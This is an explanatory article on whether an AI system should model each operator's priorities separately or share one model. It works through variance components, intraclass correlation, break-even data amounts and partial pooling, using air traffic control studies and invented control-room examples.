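# When disagreement between operators justifies personalised models of their intent

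## Operators, intent models and the choice between one and many

An intent model is the part of an AI system that predicts what the person directing the system wants done. In control rooms, drone squadrons and hospital wards, many people might direct the same system, and they rank their goals differently. A designer can build one intent model for everyone, one for each group of like-minded people, or one for each person.

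*Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) reports a simple case of such a difference. The researchers showed nine trainee air traffic controllers and five experienced ones a simulated conflict between two aircraft, A and B, flying at the same speed towards the same point at right angles, so the geometry favoured neither. Unless somebody intervened, the aircraft would breach the minimum separation of five nautical miles 104 seconds into the scenario. Each participant met the conflict four times, and the researchers mirrored it and mixed it with other scenarios so that nobody would recognise it. One trainee chose to redirect aircraft A all four times, while another always chose aircraft B. Both had finished their basic training, and both approaches could solve the problem. Software that always proposed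 redirecting A would have matched only the first trainee's choices.

A controller's choice of which aircraft to move may be little more than habit. The distance to leave between two aircraft is closer to a question of goals, since a wider gap adds safety margin but usually requires a longer detour. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave controllers in Italy and Sweden advice from an algorithm that aimed at a fixed distance. In one Italian scenario, with the advice fully explained on screen, controllers who habitually left a distance close to the algorithm's target changed the proposed distance by a median of zero. Those whose habits were further from the target changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The pattern did not hold on every measure, and in another scenario the second group agreed with the advice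 more than the first.

### What an intent model contains

In research on intent models, an operator is someone, such as a controller, dispatcher or clinician, who directs or supervises an automated system at work. AI companies also use the word for businesses that deploy their models.

An operator's intent covers what to do and how to do it. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, concentrates on how. For the same task of watching a target, a drone crew may fly fast and burn more fuel if the adversary can detect the aircraft, or fly slowly to stay overhead longer if the adversary is less capable. An operator can state the task in a command, but explaining every such trade-off would require constant communication, so Schneider proposes that software estimate the trade-offs from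 the situation.

His intent model has two components. The first is a ranked list of conflicting goals, such as staying in the air for a long time, reaching a target on time and keeping the freedom to manoeuvre. Differences in priorities appear in this ranking. The second is a list of constraints, such as a minimum safe altitude. The system may sacrifice one goal for another, but it may break a constraint only if the constraint is soft and the operator overrides it, as a pilot must override the minimum altitude to land.

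Schneider asked seven drone operators, who had 1,489 flight hours on average, to rank the same nine goals at 19 set points across three simulated missions. At 17 of the points, their rankings were more alike than expected by chance. Yet at 12 of the 19, the typical gap between two operators' rankings was significantly larger than the gap produced by swapping the first goal with the ninth. When Schneider left out the operators who diverged most, the number of such points fell from 12 to 4. He concludes that one model for the whole role is probably feasible with more training, but also that the divergent operators are a reason to tailor estimates to individuals.

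Schneider's data make it hard to choose between those readings. Each operator ranked the goals only once at each point, so we can't tell whether they would give the same ranking again. He also told the operators to put currently irrelevant goals at the bottom in any order, so some of the measured disagreement is meaningless.

A ranking shows the order of the goals but not how much more important one is than another. An intent model can instead represent priorities as weights, which are numbers that add up to 1 and determine how much each goal counts when an action does well on one goal and badly on another.

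In an invented example, a control room has 20 operators and an AI system that proposes how to handle incidents. Each operator states, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much weight safety margin should get against delay. The mean is 60, or a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on avoiding delay. The operators' stable views vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 8 points, so roughly two thirds of them lie between 52 and 68. Each operator's judgements of the same case also vary between occasions, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so someone whose stable view is 60 could easily answer 44 one day and 76 another. The between-operator variance is therefore τ² = 8² = 64, and the within-operator variance is σ² = 16² = 256.

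### How a system learns priorities from choices

Operators at work seldom state a weight. They make choices, and the system has to infer the weights from them. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, take as the starting point for learning what users of language models prefer. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each option a score r and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

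P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Suppose the system in the invented control room can either hold traffic or release it. Holding scores 9 out of 10 on safety and 1 on avoiding delay, while releasing scores 4 on safety and 8.5 on avoiding delay. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the following predictions for three operators.

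| Weight on safety | Score for holding | Score for releasing | Predicted chance that the operator holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 5.16 | 6.16 | 27% |
| 0.60 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 50% |
| 0.68 | 6.44 | 5.44 | 73% |

The first and last operators are one standard deviation either side of the mean, and their likely choices are opposite.

Fitting reverses this calculation, starting from recorded choices and searching for the weights that make them most probable. For each choice, the software computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the operator took. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. The software adjusts the weights to make the sum of the penalties as small as possible.

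A model that fits an operator's past choices well may still predict new ones poorly. Designers therefore set some recorded choices aside before fitting and measure the share of them that the model predicts correctly, called its held-out accuracy. If a designer fits a model to 80 of an operator's 100 recorded choices and it correctly predicts 15 of the other 20, its held-out accuracy is 75%.

Overfitting occurs when a model fits accidents of the data as well as the operator's real priorities. An operator in the invented control room might have a stable weight of 60 but answer 78 and 74 on two tense days. A model fitted only to those two answers will put the weight at 76. It will match them closely but overestimate how much the operator prioritises safety afterwards. An overfitted model usually has high accuracy on the choices used for fitting and much lower accuracy on the held-out ones.

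Low held-out accuracy can also result from randomness in the operator's own choices. The operator in the middle row of the table is equally likely to hold or release, so even a model with exactly the right weight can predict that choice only half the time, and adding parameters would not improve its accuracy.

### Three designs and what each one risks

A shared model, fitted to everyone's data and used for everyone, may average away real differences. One operator in the control room might always hold traffic in the case above, while a colleague always releases it. If the shared model predicts holding at 73%, its penalty is 0.31 for the first operator's choice and 1.31 for the second's, an average of 0.81. If it predicts 50%, the penalty is 0.69 for each. Fitting therefore moves the model's prediction to 50%, which describes neither operator. Lee and colleagues describe an equivalent case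 for language models, in which one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and the shared model ends up scoring the two answers about the same.

Designers who use group models, each fitted to and used for a subset of the operators, risk putting people in the wrong group. The right group for a person can depend on which feature of their behaviour the designer looks at. In the simulation with aircraft A and B, Westin and colleagues found a participant who looks erratic when judged by which aircraft they moved, since they moved A twice and B twice, but who made B pass behind A all four times.

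A model fitted to one operator's data alone risks fitting noise, because one person rarely supplies much data. In PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbots that Lee and colleagues use as a benchmark, the average user contributed 5.7 conversations. In Westin and colleagues' study with Italian and Swedish controllers, each participant solved 36 conflicts in advance, too few to train adequate personal models. The researchers instead built these models by hand from the patterns they saw in each controller's solutions. Their group model for the Italian simulation, trained on 720 solutions, performed adequately.

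Individual models require operators who are consistent enough with themselves and different enough from one another, as *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2020) states for air traffic control. If an operator is inconsistent, a personal model has no stable preference to capture. A shared model is enough when operators are so alike that their personal models would be much the same. Neither condition is guaranteed, even among professionals. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which covers 16 papers, reports that controllers differ in which strategies they prefer and how closely they stick to them.

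Westin and colleagues see little reason to personalise for tasks where the best solution is unambiguous or where operators already agree on how to act.

The invented control room falls between the two conditions. Its operators differ from one another by a standard deviation of 8 points, but each operator's own answers vary by twice as much. A personal model based on a handful of one person's answers could therefore be badly wrong, while one based on several hundred would capture that person's stable view quite well. The break-even number lies somewhere between, and is the number of judgements per operator above which a separate model predicts that operator better than a shared one.

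The choice between one model and many also depends on development work and accountability, not only on prediction. Schneider points out that when operators agree closely enough, developers can build a system without knowing which people will work with it. With twenty personal models, developers lose that advantage and have to test each model, then retest it after every update. Personal models also copy people's faults. Schneider's framework represents an operator's priorities whether or not they suit the situation, and it leaves criticism of the operator out of its scope. If the control-room system holds traffic for one operator but releases it for a colleague facing the same incident, and one of those decisions ends badly, somebody has to explain why the system treated the two cases differently and who approved that.

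## Telling real differences between operators from their own inconsistency

Suppose the manager of the invented control room shows one incident to two operators picked at random and asks each for a weight on safety. On average, their answers will differ by about 20 points out of 100. This gap alone doesn't justify building personal models, because it could come from real differences between the operators or from inconsistency in each operator's own answers.

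In the room described so far, τ² is 64 and σ² is 256. In a second invented room the values are swapped, so the operators hold very different stable views but each answers consistently. The total is 320 in both rooms, so the manager can tell them apart only by asking the same operator twice.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Between-operator variance τ² | 64 | 256 |
| Within-operator variance σ² | 256 | 64 |
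| Average gap between two operators | 20 points | 20 points |
| Average gap between two answers from one operator | 18 points | 9 points |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The intraclass correlation, τ² / (τ² + σ²), is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from stable differences between operators. In the first room, operators disagree with a colleague hardly more than with themselves, so personal models would improve little on a shared one. In the second room, a shared model would be wrong about most people in a predictable way, and personal models could correct those errors. The manager can't determine which room this is by counting disagreements between operators, however many pairs are compared.

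Medicine has the same problem. In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (2018), the statistician Senn objects to the assumption that a patient's response to a drug is a stable personal property. He describes a trial in which 71 patients received a drug at two doses. According to a partial reprint of his article, Genetic Literacy Project's *The problem with personalized medicine is that statistics are being misinterpreted* (2018), 20 patients responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and 8 only to the lower. The last group is odd because a drug that works at a low dose should also work at a higher one. Senn attributes this to patients' responses varying from occasion to occasion. A doctor who had seen only the low-dose results would have labelled 28 patients as responders, including those eight.

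Senn (2016), in *Mastering variation*, concludes that the common belief in a strong personal element in response to treatment lacks sound statistical evidence. Patients may still respond differently from one another, but most trials can't establish whether they do.

### Splitting the variation into parts

Designers can tell real differences between operators from each operator's own inconsistency by repeating their observations. According to *Response heterogeneity*, an article on psychiatry and chronic pain, researchers must replicate at the level at which they claim a difference. To show that a particular patient responds to a particular drug, they must give that patient both the drug and a placebo more than once. Similarly, a designer must put a certain kind of incident to an operator more than once to show that the operator puts extra weight on safety in it.

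An operator who recognises a repeated case may give their earlier answer from memory, which makes σ² look too small and the intraclass correlation too high. Researchers therefore rotate maps, change names and mix the repeats with new cases so that operators don't notice the repetition.

With several operators, several cases and at least two repeats of each case, a designer can split every judgement into an overall average plus four parts:

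judgement = average + operator + case + operator-by-case + residual

The case part is what all operators share, such as giving safety more weight when there is smoke in a tunnel than when a lorry has stalled. It varies a lot from case to case but involves no disagreement between operators. The operator part is a person's general leaning, which a system could allow for with a single number per person. The operator-by-case part covers differences that appear only in some situations, as when one operator is more cautious than colleagues at night but not during the day. A personal model needs more detail to capture these differences. The residual is whatever still changes when the same operator judges the same case again.

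Without repeats, the operator-by-case part can't be separated from the residual. With only one case, τ² combines the operator's general leaning with their reaction to that case.

In *A little bit me, a little bit you*, Senn (2016) works through a simulated example in which twelve patients with a chronic respiratory disease each try treatments A and B three times, and a test measures how much air they can breathe out in one second. B beats A by 189 millilitres on average. The average difference for individual patients ranges from 50 to 348 millilitres, but most of this variation is noise, so it is a weak reason to personalise prescriptions. The patient-by-treatment mean square, which measures how much the benefit varied between patients, is 14,501, against 11,842 for the residual. Chance alone would produce a ratio at least this large (1.22) about a third of the time. The estimated variance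 of the patients' true differences is 1,772 (a standard deviation of 42 millilitres), about 18% of the variance in the patients' averages.

*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, an article on trials that repeatedly compare treatments within a single patient, recommends using the size of this interaction to judge whether looking for ways to personalise treatment is worthwhile. Designers of intent models can apply the same test before building personalised ones.

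### What twenty operators and six repeats can establish

In the invented control room, the manager shows each of the 20 operators the same disguised incident six times and collects 120 judgements. The calculation has four steps.

1. Average each operator's six answers.
2. Compute the variance of the 20 averages and multiply it by six. This is the mean square between operators.
3. Compute the variance of each operator's answers around their own average, then take the mean over all 20 operators. This is the mean square within operators.
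4. Estimate τ² as (mean square between − mean square within) / 6.

The subtraction is necessary because averages of six noisy answers would differ somewhat even if all the operators held the same view. In the first room, the expected mean squares are 256 within operators and 256 + 6 × 64 = 640 between them. The formula gives (640 − 256) / 6 = 64, which is the correct variance between operators. The ratio of the two mean squares, F, is 640 / 256 = 2.5. It would be close to 1 if the operators had no stable differences.

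The intraclass correlation is (F − 1) / (F + 5), which gives 1.5 / 7.5 = 0.2. To get a 95% interval, the manager uses two values from standard tables for 20 operators and six repeats. Dividing 2.5 by 1.87 gives a lower limit for F of about 1.34, and multiplying 2.5 by 2.22 gives an upper limit of about 5.54. The same formula converts these limits into an interval for the correlation from 0.05 to 0.43.

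That range is very wide, from stable differences that hardly matter to ones that make up over two fifths of the variation. The study can still tell the two rooms apart, since the expected F in the second room is 25 and the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.90. But if the true value is low, the manager will learn only that it is low. In about one in six such studies of the first room, F would fall short of the usual 5% significance threshold, and the manager might wrongly conclude that the operators don't differ.

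Doubling the repeats to 12 narrows the first room's interval only to 0.09–0.39, because there are still just 20 operators. The calculation of how much data a separate model needs also uses the estimates of τ² and σ², so its result is uncertain too.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

MUFASA, a European research project on automation in air traffic control, tested whether controllers would accept their own decisions when a machine appeared to propose them. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the study in detail. Sixteen professional controllers at Shannon in Ireland, three of them finishing their on-the-job training, first worked by hand through 16 two-minute scenarios, each with one planned conflict between two aircraft. The 16 were rotated and relabelled versions of just four scenarios.

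The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advice. In the final week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios again with a system that proposed a solution to each conflict and gave them 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the 512 proposals were disguised replays of the controller's own earlier solutions. The other half were workable solutions from colleagues who had handled the conflict differently, for example by moving the other aircraft. The controllers thought all the proposals came from automation, and they later said they hadn't recognised the replays.

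The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking an average of 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. Matching a controller's own approach therefore made a real difference. But the controllers also rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project, gives the number as 61 of 256, or 23.8%. Westin's dissertation gives 64, or 25%, which fits its total of 337 accepted proposals.

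That quarter is the rejection rate a designer should expect even when advice matches what the operator did before. Controllers rejected 43.4% of their colleagues' solutions, so more than half of those rejections might reflect the controllers' own inconsistency rather than disagreement over how to work. Subtracting the expected quarter leaves 18 to 20 percentage points that depend on whose solution it was.

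Even the remaining gap probably overstates how much two typical controllers differ, because the researchers deliberately chose colleagues' solutions that contrasted with the controller's own. A colleague picked at random would often have chosen the same solution as the controller.

The floor may be too high, because the manual runs always came first. Controllers may have learned better solutions before they saw the replays, and some may have rejected advice because it came from a machine. Controllers also took longer to reject a colleague's solution (7.2 seconds) than one of their own (6.0 seconds). Westin had expected them to reject a colleague's solution faster because the mismatch would be clear, and he suspects that some replays weren't representative of the controller's usual style.

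Controllers also accepted more proposals when they were busy (74.6%, compared with 57.0% in quieter scenarios), perhaps because they had less time to evaluate them. A noise floor measured in a quiet simulation may therefore be wrong for a busy shift.

### Why they rejected them

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations with the 14 Swedish trainees and experienced controllers who had solved the conflict between aircraft A and B. Controllers might be inconsistent, they might distrust the source of the advice, or the display might not show the reasons for a solution clearly enough.

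To test for distrust, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so the label could have made almost no difference to acceptance. In a questionnaire, two controllers agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

The nine trainees used two displays, one of which showed more about how the aircraft constrained each other. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, and the choice of display made no difference to acceptance. The difference between 14 and 12 is in the same direction as in the Irish experiment, but it is far too small to be statistically significant in a group this size.

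Inconsistency remained a plausible explanation, but how inconsistent participants appeared depended on what counted as doing the same thing. Westin and colleagues called a participant consistent if they did the same thing in at least three of the four disguised repeats. Three of the 14 participants met this standard when the aircraft, type of instruction and direction of turn all had to match, while 11 met it when all that had to match was whether the aircraft they moved first went in front of the other one or behind it.

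The second result is weaker than it seems. With two options and four repeats, someone choosing by coin toss has a 62.5% chance of making the same choice at least three times, so chance would make about nine of the 14 participants look consistent. However, six participants made the same choice all four times, and coin tossing would produce only about two. Four of the six always went behind and two always went in front, so at least some of them had stable and opposite ways of working.

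Timing was less regular. Eight participants first acted within the same 15-second window in all four runs, while each of the other six varied by 22 to 35 seconds. An intent model might therefore be much better at predicting what an operator will do than when they'll do it.

Westin later combined the data from these experiments with those from the Irish one. He found that controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind another, but inconsistent in details such as the exact change of heading. A designer should measure consistency for the choice the system has to predict, since a high intraclass correlation for one choice doesn't imply a high one for another. Consistency may also affect a personal model's accuracy, which later trials with controllers examined.

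### Repeating the same judgement over two weeks

The air traffic experiments used few repeats. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) collected many more, though from members of the public. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. The larger of the paper's two studies described patients by expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. Its analysis covered the 52 of 82 recruits who gave at least 300 answers.

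The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their own more frequent choice, so the minimum is 50%. Stability was about 99% or higher on the three repeated pairs with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% on the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

For one controversial pair, much of the disagreement remains after this correction. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, but average individual stability was 86.4%. With two options and a split this even, the total variance is about 0.25. The average and spread of the stability scores imply a within-person variance of roughly 0.10. The intraclass correlation is therefore about 0.6, so most of the split came from people who consistently held different views.

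A second analysis by Boerstler and colleagues seems to point the other way, but it probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. The researchers fitted models to participants' answers and compared the models' predictions over all 5.76 million possible pairs. Models of the same person, each fitted to a different session, agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, while models of different people, each fitted to all of a person's sessions, agreed on 73.4%. The researchers call the small gap surprising, but the comparison is uneven because the models fitted to all sessions contained less noise. Models fitted to separate sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule.

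Participants were least consistent when the weights estimated from their own answers gave the two patients similar priority. This makes it harder to choose test cases, because the close cases that are most useful for learning how an operator trades one goal against another also produce the least stable answers. Using only close cases would exaggerate how inconsistent operators are in ordinary work, but with only obvious cases they would all appear consistent and in agreement. To estimate how much a personal model would help in use, the designer needs a mix of cases that resembles the operators' real caseload.

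### Stable disagreements that are not about priorities

Repeated trials separate stable differences between operators from noise, but a stable difference may not be a difference in priorities. For example, an operator who misunderstands the display the same way every day will also look consistent.

Differences in the cases operators handle are often the easiest cause of apparent disagreement to remove. In the invented control room, an operator who works nights may hold traffic more often because night incidents are more dangerous. Logs would then show a difference from the day shift even if everyone had the same priorities. Giving all operators the same set of cases removes this difference, as does assigning incoming incidents at random where that is safe. Workload also needs to be equalised or randomised, since the Irish controllers accepted more advice of every kind when they were busy.

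Operators may also know different things. If one has heard that a repair crew is already on site and another hasn't, their choices will differ even if they rank safety and delay the same way. In a simulation, the designer can give everyone the same screen and briefing. Experienced operators will still bring their own expectations, so the designer should also ask each of them what they expect to happen under each option. If two operators predict different delays, their disagreement is at least partly about facts.

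A lack of skill or confidence can look like caution. An operator who doubts that they can release traffic smoothly may hold it, while a more skilled colleague with the same priorities releases it. The designer can reduce the effect of skill by describing the outcomes and asking which one the operator prefers. A choice between "no added risk and a ten-minute delay" and "slightly more risk and no delay" doesn't depend on anyone's ability to control traffic. If those answers differ greatly from the operator's choices in a full simulation, that would suggest that skill or confidence is involved.

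The Swedish experiment had a similar ambiguity. In 22 of 56 runs, participants needed more than one action to solve the planned conflict. Westin and colleagues think some participants deliberately split the detour between the two aircraft, which fits the 13 runs where the actions came within ten seconds of each other. In other runs, participants may have had to repair a failed first attempt, or may have misread a light grey warning area and believed a tighter turn was safe. A model fitted to all 22 runs would treat some errors as preferences.

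Operators can also read the question differently. When asked how much weight safety should get, one may think of deaths and another of minor damage. Concrete choices are less open to interpretation than abstract weights, and a designer can ask operators to restate a question in their own words before answering. Boerstler and colleagues checked for slips by asking participants in the larger study to confirm every choice. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials on the repeated pairs, so pressing the wrong button can't explain much of the instability. Haste doesn't explain it either, since on the controversial pairs participants took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice.

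Even after these checks, some stable differences will be habits that operators picked up from an instructor. Senn suggests that reducing variation in medical practice might improve health as much as tailoring treatment to patients. Similarly, agreeing on a common procedure might serve a control room better than building 20 models of its operators' habits.

### Change over weeks and months

Two weeks is short compared with how long an intent model stays in use, and so is the gap of about three weeks between the original decisions and the MUFASA replays. Neither the replays nor the kidney study can show whether an operator's priorities will be the same a year later.

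Testing everyone on a single day makes it harder to tell real differences between operators from their own inconsistency. A tired or anxious operator may give six similar answers that afternoon, and the calculation will count the effect of that mood as part of their stable view. The designer should spread the repeats over several days, then run another block some months later.

The manager of the invented control room could detect drift by collecting six answers from each operator in January and six more in April. An average of six answers has a noise variance of 256 / 6, or about 43, so the difference between an operator's two averages should have a variance of about 85 from noise alone, which is a standard deviation of 9.2 points. If the manager finds a standard deviation of 12.2 points across the 20 operators, the variance is about 149. The excess of 64 comes from real change in the operators'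 views, with a standard deviation of 8 points over three months. This is as large as the spread between the operators' stable views, so a personal model fitted in January would be badly out of date by April.

A change that affects everyone is simpler to handle. If all the operators become more cautious after a serious accident, the differences between them stay much the same, so the designer can update one shared model or shift all the personal ones by the same amount. When operators change in different directions, each personal model needs fresh judgements from its own operator, and the designer has to keep collecting them for as long as the system is in use.

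## How much data a separate model needs

With estimates of the variance between operators, τ², and the variance within each operator, σ², the manager of the hypothetical control room can calculate the break-even number by comparing the error of a separate model with that of a shared one.

### The break-even number

Suppose m operators each judge the same kind of incident n times. The designer wants to estimate each operator's stable view, and measures error as the average squared distance between the estimate and that view.

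The separate estimate is the mean of the operator's own n judgements. Its only error is the noise that remains after averaging:

separate error = σ²/n

The shared estimate is the mean of all mn judgements. Averaging so many reduces the noise to σ²/(mn), but the gap between the operator and the team's average remains however much data the team supplies. The variance of that gap is slightly below τ², because the operator belongs to the team and pulls the average a little towards their own view:

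shared error = τ²(m − 1)/m + σ²/(mn)

Subtracting the separate error from the shared error gives

difference = ((m − 1)/m) × (τ² − σ²/n)

With two or more operators, the first factor is positive, so the separate estimate is better exactly when τ² exceeds σ²/n, or equivalently when n exceeds σ²/τ². This threshold does not depend on the size of the team. A larger team reduces the noise in the shared average but also reduces the weight of each operator's own view, and these two effects cancel at the threshold.

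In the first room, σ²/τ² is 256/64, so the break-even number is four judgements per operator. At that point both estimates have an error of 64, and from the fifth judgement onwards the separate one is better. In the second room, where the variances are swapped, the break-even number is 64/256, or a quarter, so even a single answer from an operator is a better guide to their view than the average of everybody's answers.

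The break-even number depends only on the intraclass correlation and equals (1 − correlation)/correlation. For the controversial kidney pair in Boerstler and colleagues' study, the correlation was about 0.6, so the break-even number was about 0.7. One answer from a participant would therefore have been more informative about that participant than the group's even split.

An uncertain correlation makes the break-even number uncertain too. The manager's study, which collected six answers from each of 20 operators, gave an interval for the correlation from 0.05 to 0.43. This corresponds to break-even numbers from nearly 20 down to just over 1. If the true number is 4, the manager already has enough data to model each operator's view of that incident.

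The break-even number also applies on average across operators. For a particular operator in a large team, the squared distance between their stable view and the average replaces τ². A separate model for an operator 16 points from the average breaks even at one judgement (256/16²), while a model for an operator 2 points away needs 64 (256/2²). The manager doesn't know in advance how far each operator is from the average.

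### Partial pooling

Neither estimate uses all the available information. The separate one ignores what colleagues' answers imply about the likely range of views, and the shared one gives the operator's own answers no more weight than anyone else's. Partial pooling mixes the two:

estimate = Z × (operator's own mean) + (1 − Z) × (average of all operators)

If the manager knows the team's average, the error of this mixture is Z²σ²/n + (1 − Z)²τ². The first term is noise from the operator's own answers, and the second comes from pulling the estimate towards colleagues who may think differently. The sum is smallest when

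Z = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

The break-even number in the denominator is the number of judgements at which an operator's own data get half the weight. Suppose an operator in the first room has made two judgements, averaging 72. Z is 2/6, so the estimate moves a third of the way from the team's average of 60, to 64. With twelve judgements averaging 72, Z is 12/16 and the estimate is 69. A new operator starts at 60.

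Substituting this value of Z into the error gives σ²/(n + σ²/τ²), which is the error of a separate estimate with σ²/τ² extra judgements. In the first room σ²/τ² is four, so knowing the team's average reduces the error as much as four more judgements from each operator would.

In practice, the manager has to estimate the average from the same 20 people, which adds a little error. The table shows the squared errors in the first room.

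| Judgements per operator | Separate | Shared | Partial pooling, average known | Partial pooling, average estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 74 | 51 | 61 |
| 2 | 128 | 67 | 43 | 47 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 32 | 34 |
| 12 | 21 | 62 | 16 | 16 |
| 40 | 6 | 61 | 6 | 6 |

With two judgements, the typical error, in points on the original scale, is 11.3 for a separate estimate, 8.2 for a shared one and 6.9 for partial pooling with an estimated average. By 40 judgements, pooling is barely more accurate than using the operator's own data alone.

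Insurers worked out this formula because they face the same problem with premiums. *Experience rating in subsets of risks* (Bichsel, 1967) considers subsets of policies that differ from one another but are too small for an insurer to set a premium from their own claims. American actuaries were already combining a policyholder's claims record with the record of the whole class, and they called the weight on the policyholder's record its credibility. *Experience Rating and Credibility* (Bühlmann, 1967) derives this weight by minimising the same sum of two errors. The weight is n/(n + k), where k is the average variance within a risk divided by the variance between risks. For operators, k is σ²/τ².

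Bühlmann made no assumption about the shape of either distribution, so the formula doesn't require operators' views to follow a bell curve. He did assume that observations of the same risk are independent, but noted that a designer could drop this assumption by replacing σ²/n with another function of n. Suppose half of a control-room operator's within-person variance, 128, comes from a mood that lasts all day. The mean of six answers given on different days still has an error variance of 256/6, or 43. If all six come from one afternoon, the error variance is 128 + 128/6, or about 149, so the right weight on them is 0.30 instead of 0.60.

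He also pointed out that nobody had yet worked on estimating the two variances directly from data. The mean squares the manager calculated from repeated judgements are one way to do it. Statisticians now usually treat credibility as a kind of random-effects model, in which each person or group has its own deviation from a common average. Ohlsson, an actuary who worked on Swedish motor insurance, rewrote the insurers' models in this form and remarked that credibility deserves more use in practice than it gets. The actuarial consultancy Milliman (2011) still called the version Bühlmann and Straub published in 1970 the most widely used.

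Setting Z to 0 in the formula gives the shared estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the separate one. If the designer knows the variances, the best Z will do at least as well on average as either. Statistics alone therefore sets no minimum amount of data for personalising. Even after a single judgement, moving the estimate a fifth of the way towards the operator's answer should make it more accurate on average.

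The threshold exists because building, testing, updating and explaining an operator's model takes about the same effort whether the model rests on two judgements or two hundred. Suppose the manager decides that a personal model is worth this effort only if it reduces the squared error by at least 40. In the first room, with the average known, the shared error is 64 and the pooled error after n judgements per operator is 256/(n + 4), so each operator must supply at least seven judgements. If the required reduction were 70, no amount of data would be enough, since the error can't fall by more than 64. In the second room, one judgement per operator would reduce the error from 256 to 51 and meet either requirement.

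### When partial pooling goes wrong

Partial pooling is guaranteed to beat both extremes only if the designer has the right variances. Suppose the manager overestimates τ² fourfold, at 256. With two judgements per operator, Z becomes 2/3 instead of 1/3, and the error rises from 43 to 64, no better than ignoring individual differences. Underestimating τ² fourfold raises the error less, to 52, but with twelve judgements it produces an error of 25, compared with 21 for a purely separate model. The estimate of τ² from the manager's study of 20 operators could be off by about this much.

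With few operators, such mistakes become likely. If only three people worked in the first room and each answered six times, the estimate of τ² would be zero or negative in about a third of studies, assuming the variation follows a bell curve. Software that follows the formula would then set Z to 0 and treat the three people as identical even though they differ. With 20 operators, this happens in about one in a hundred studies. A designer with a small team can borrow an estimate of τ² from a similar workplace, but the operators there may differ from one another more or less than the designer's own operators do.

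Partial pooling can also work badly for an unusual operator even when it works well for the average one. If 19 operators in a room have stable views near 58 and the last one is at 95, the mean is still about 60 and the standard deviation about 8, so the formula gives the same weights as before. After two judgements, it puts the unusual operator at about 72 on average, which is 23 points too low. After twelve, it is still 9 points too low, while a separate model would typically be off by less than 5. The other 19 gain from the pooling, so the average error hides the large error for the operator who would benefit most from a personal model.

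When operators' priorities form clusters, partial pooling pulls every estimate towards a middle position that nobody holds. Suppose half the operators are at 52 and half at 68, which again gives a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8. If the designer knows where the two clusters are, assigning each operator to the nearer one after twelve judgements gives an error of about 11, compared with 16 for partial pooling. After only two judgements, the assignment is wrong for about a quarter of operators, and the error is 61, compared with 43 for partial pooling. Assigning operators to clusters therefore helps only when there are enough data to tell which cluster each one belongs to.

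The formula also assumes that each operator's views don't change. In his report, Bühlmann praised Bichsel for studying risks that change over time, which earlier actuarial work had left out. The control room operators' views changed between January and April by a standard deviation of 8 points. If their views are as spread out in April as in January, and the average hasn't shifted, a separate model fitted to January answers will predict April views no better than January's team average, however many answers it uses. The best mixture of the two gives the operator's own January answers a weight of at most one half, and its error can't fall below about 49.

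### More weights and less informative answers

The calculation so far has involved estimating one number per operator. An intent model with several goals has a weight for each goal. Because the weights add up to 1, a model with two goals has one free weight, and a model with nine, as in Schneider's study of drone operators, has eight. If each judgement is as noisy as before and the cases vary enough to tell the goals apart, a separate estimate of d free weights has a total error of about dσ²/n. The shared estimate ignores operators' differences on every weight, so τ² becomes the sum of the variances of the individual weights. The break-even number is then about dσ²/τ².

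The break-even number depends on how many of the weights operators disagree about. If all eight vary between operators with a variance of 64 each, the summed τ² is 512 and the break-even number remains 4. If operators disagree about only one of the eight, τ² is 64 and the number rises to 32, because a separate model must also learn the seven weights on which the operator matches everyone else. Personalising only the disputed weight brings the number back to 4. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) applies this idea to language models through *reward features*, and recommends far more shared parameters than personal ones so that a model can adapt quickly to a new person.

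The amount of data needed also depends on the type of answer operators give. An operator who rates the proper weight on safety as 76 gives the designer a position on the scale, while the same operator's choice to hold traffic shows only that the weight they favoured that day was above the point where holding and releasing are equally good.

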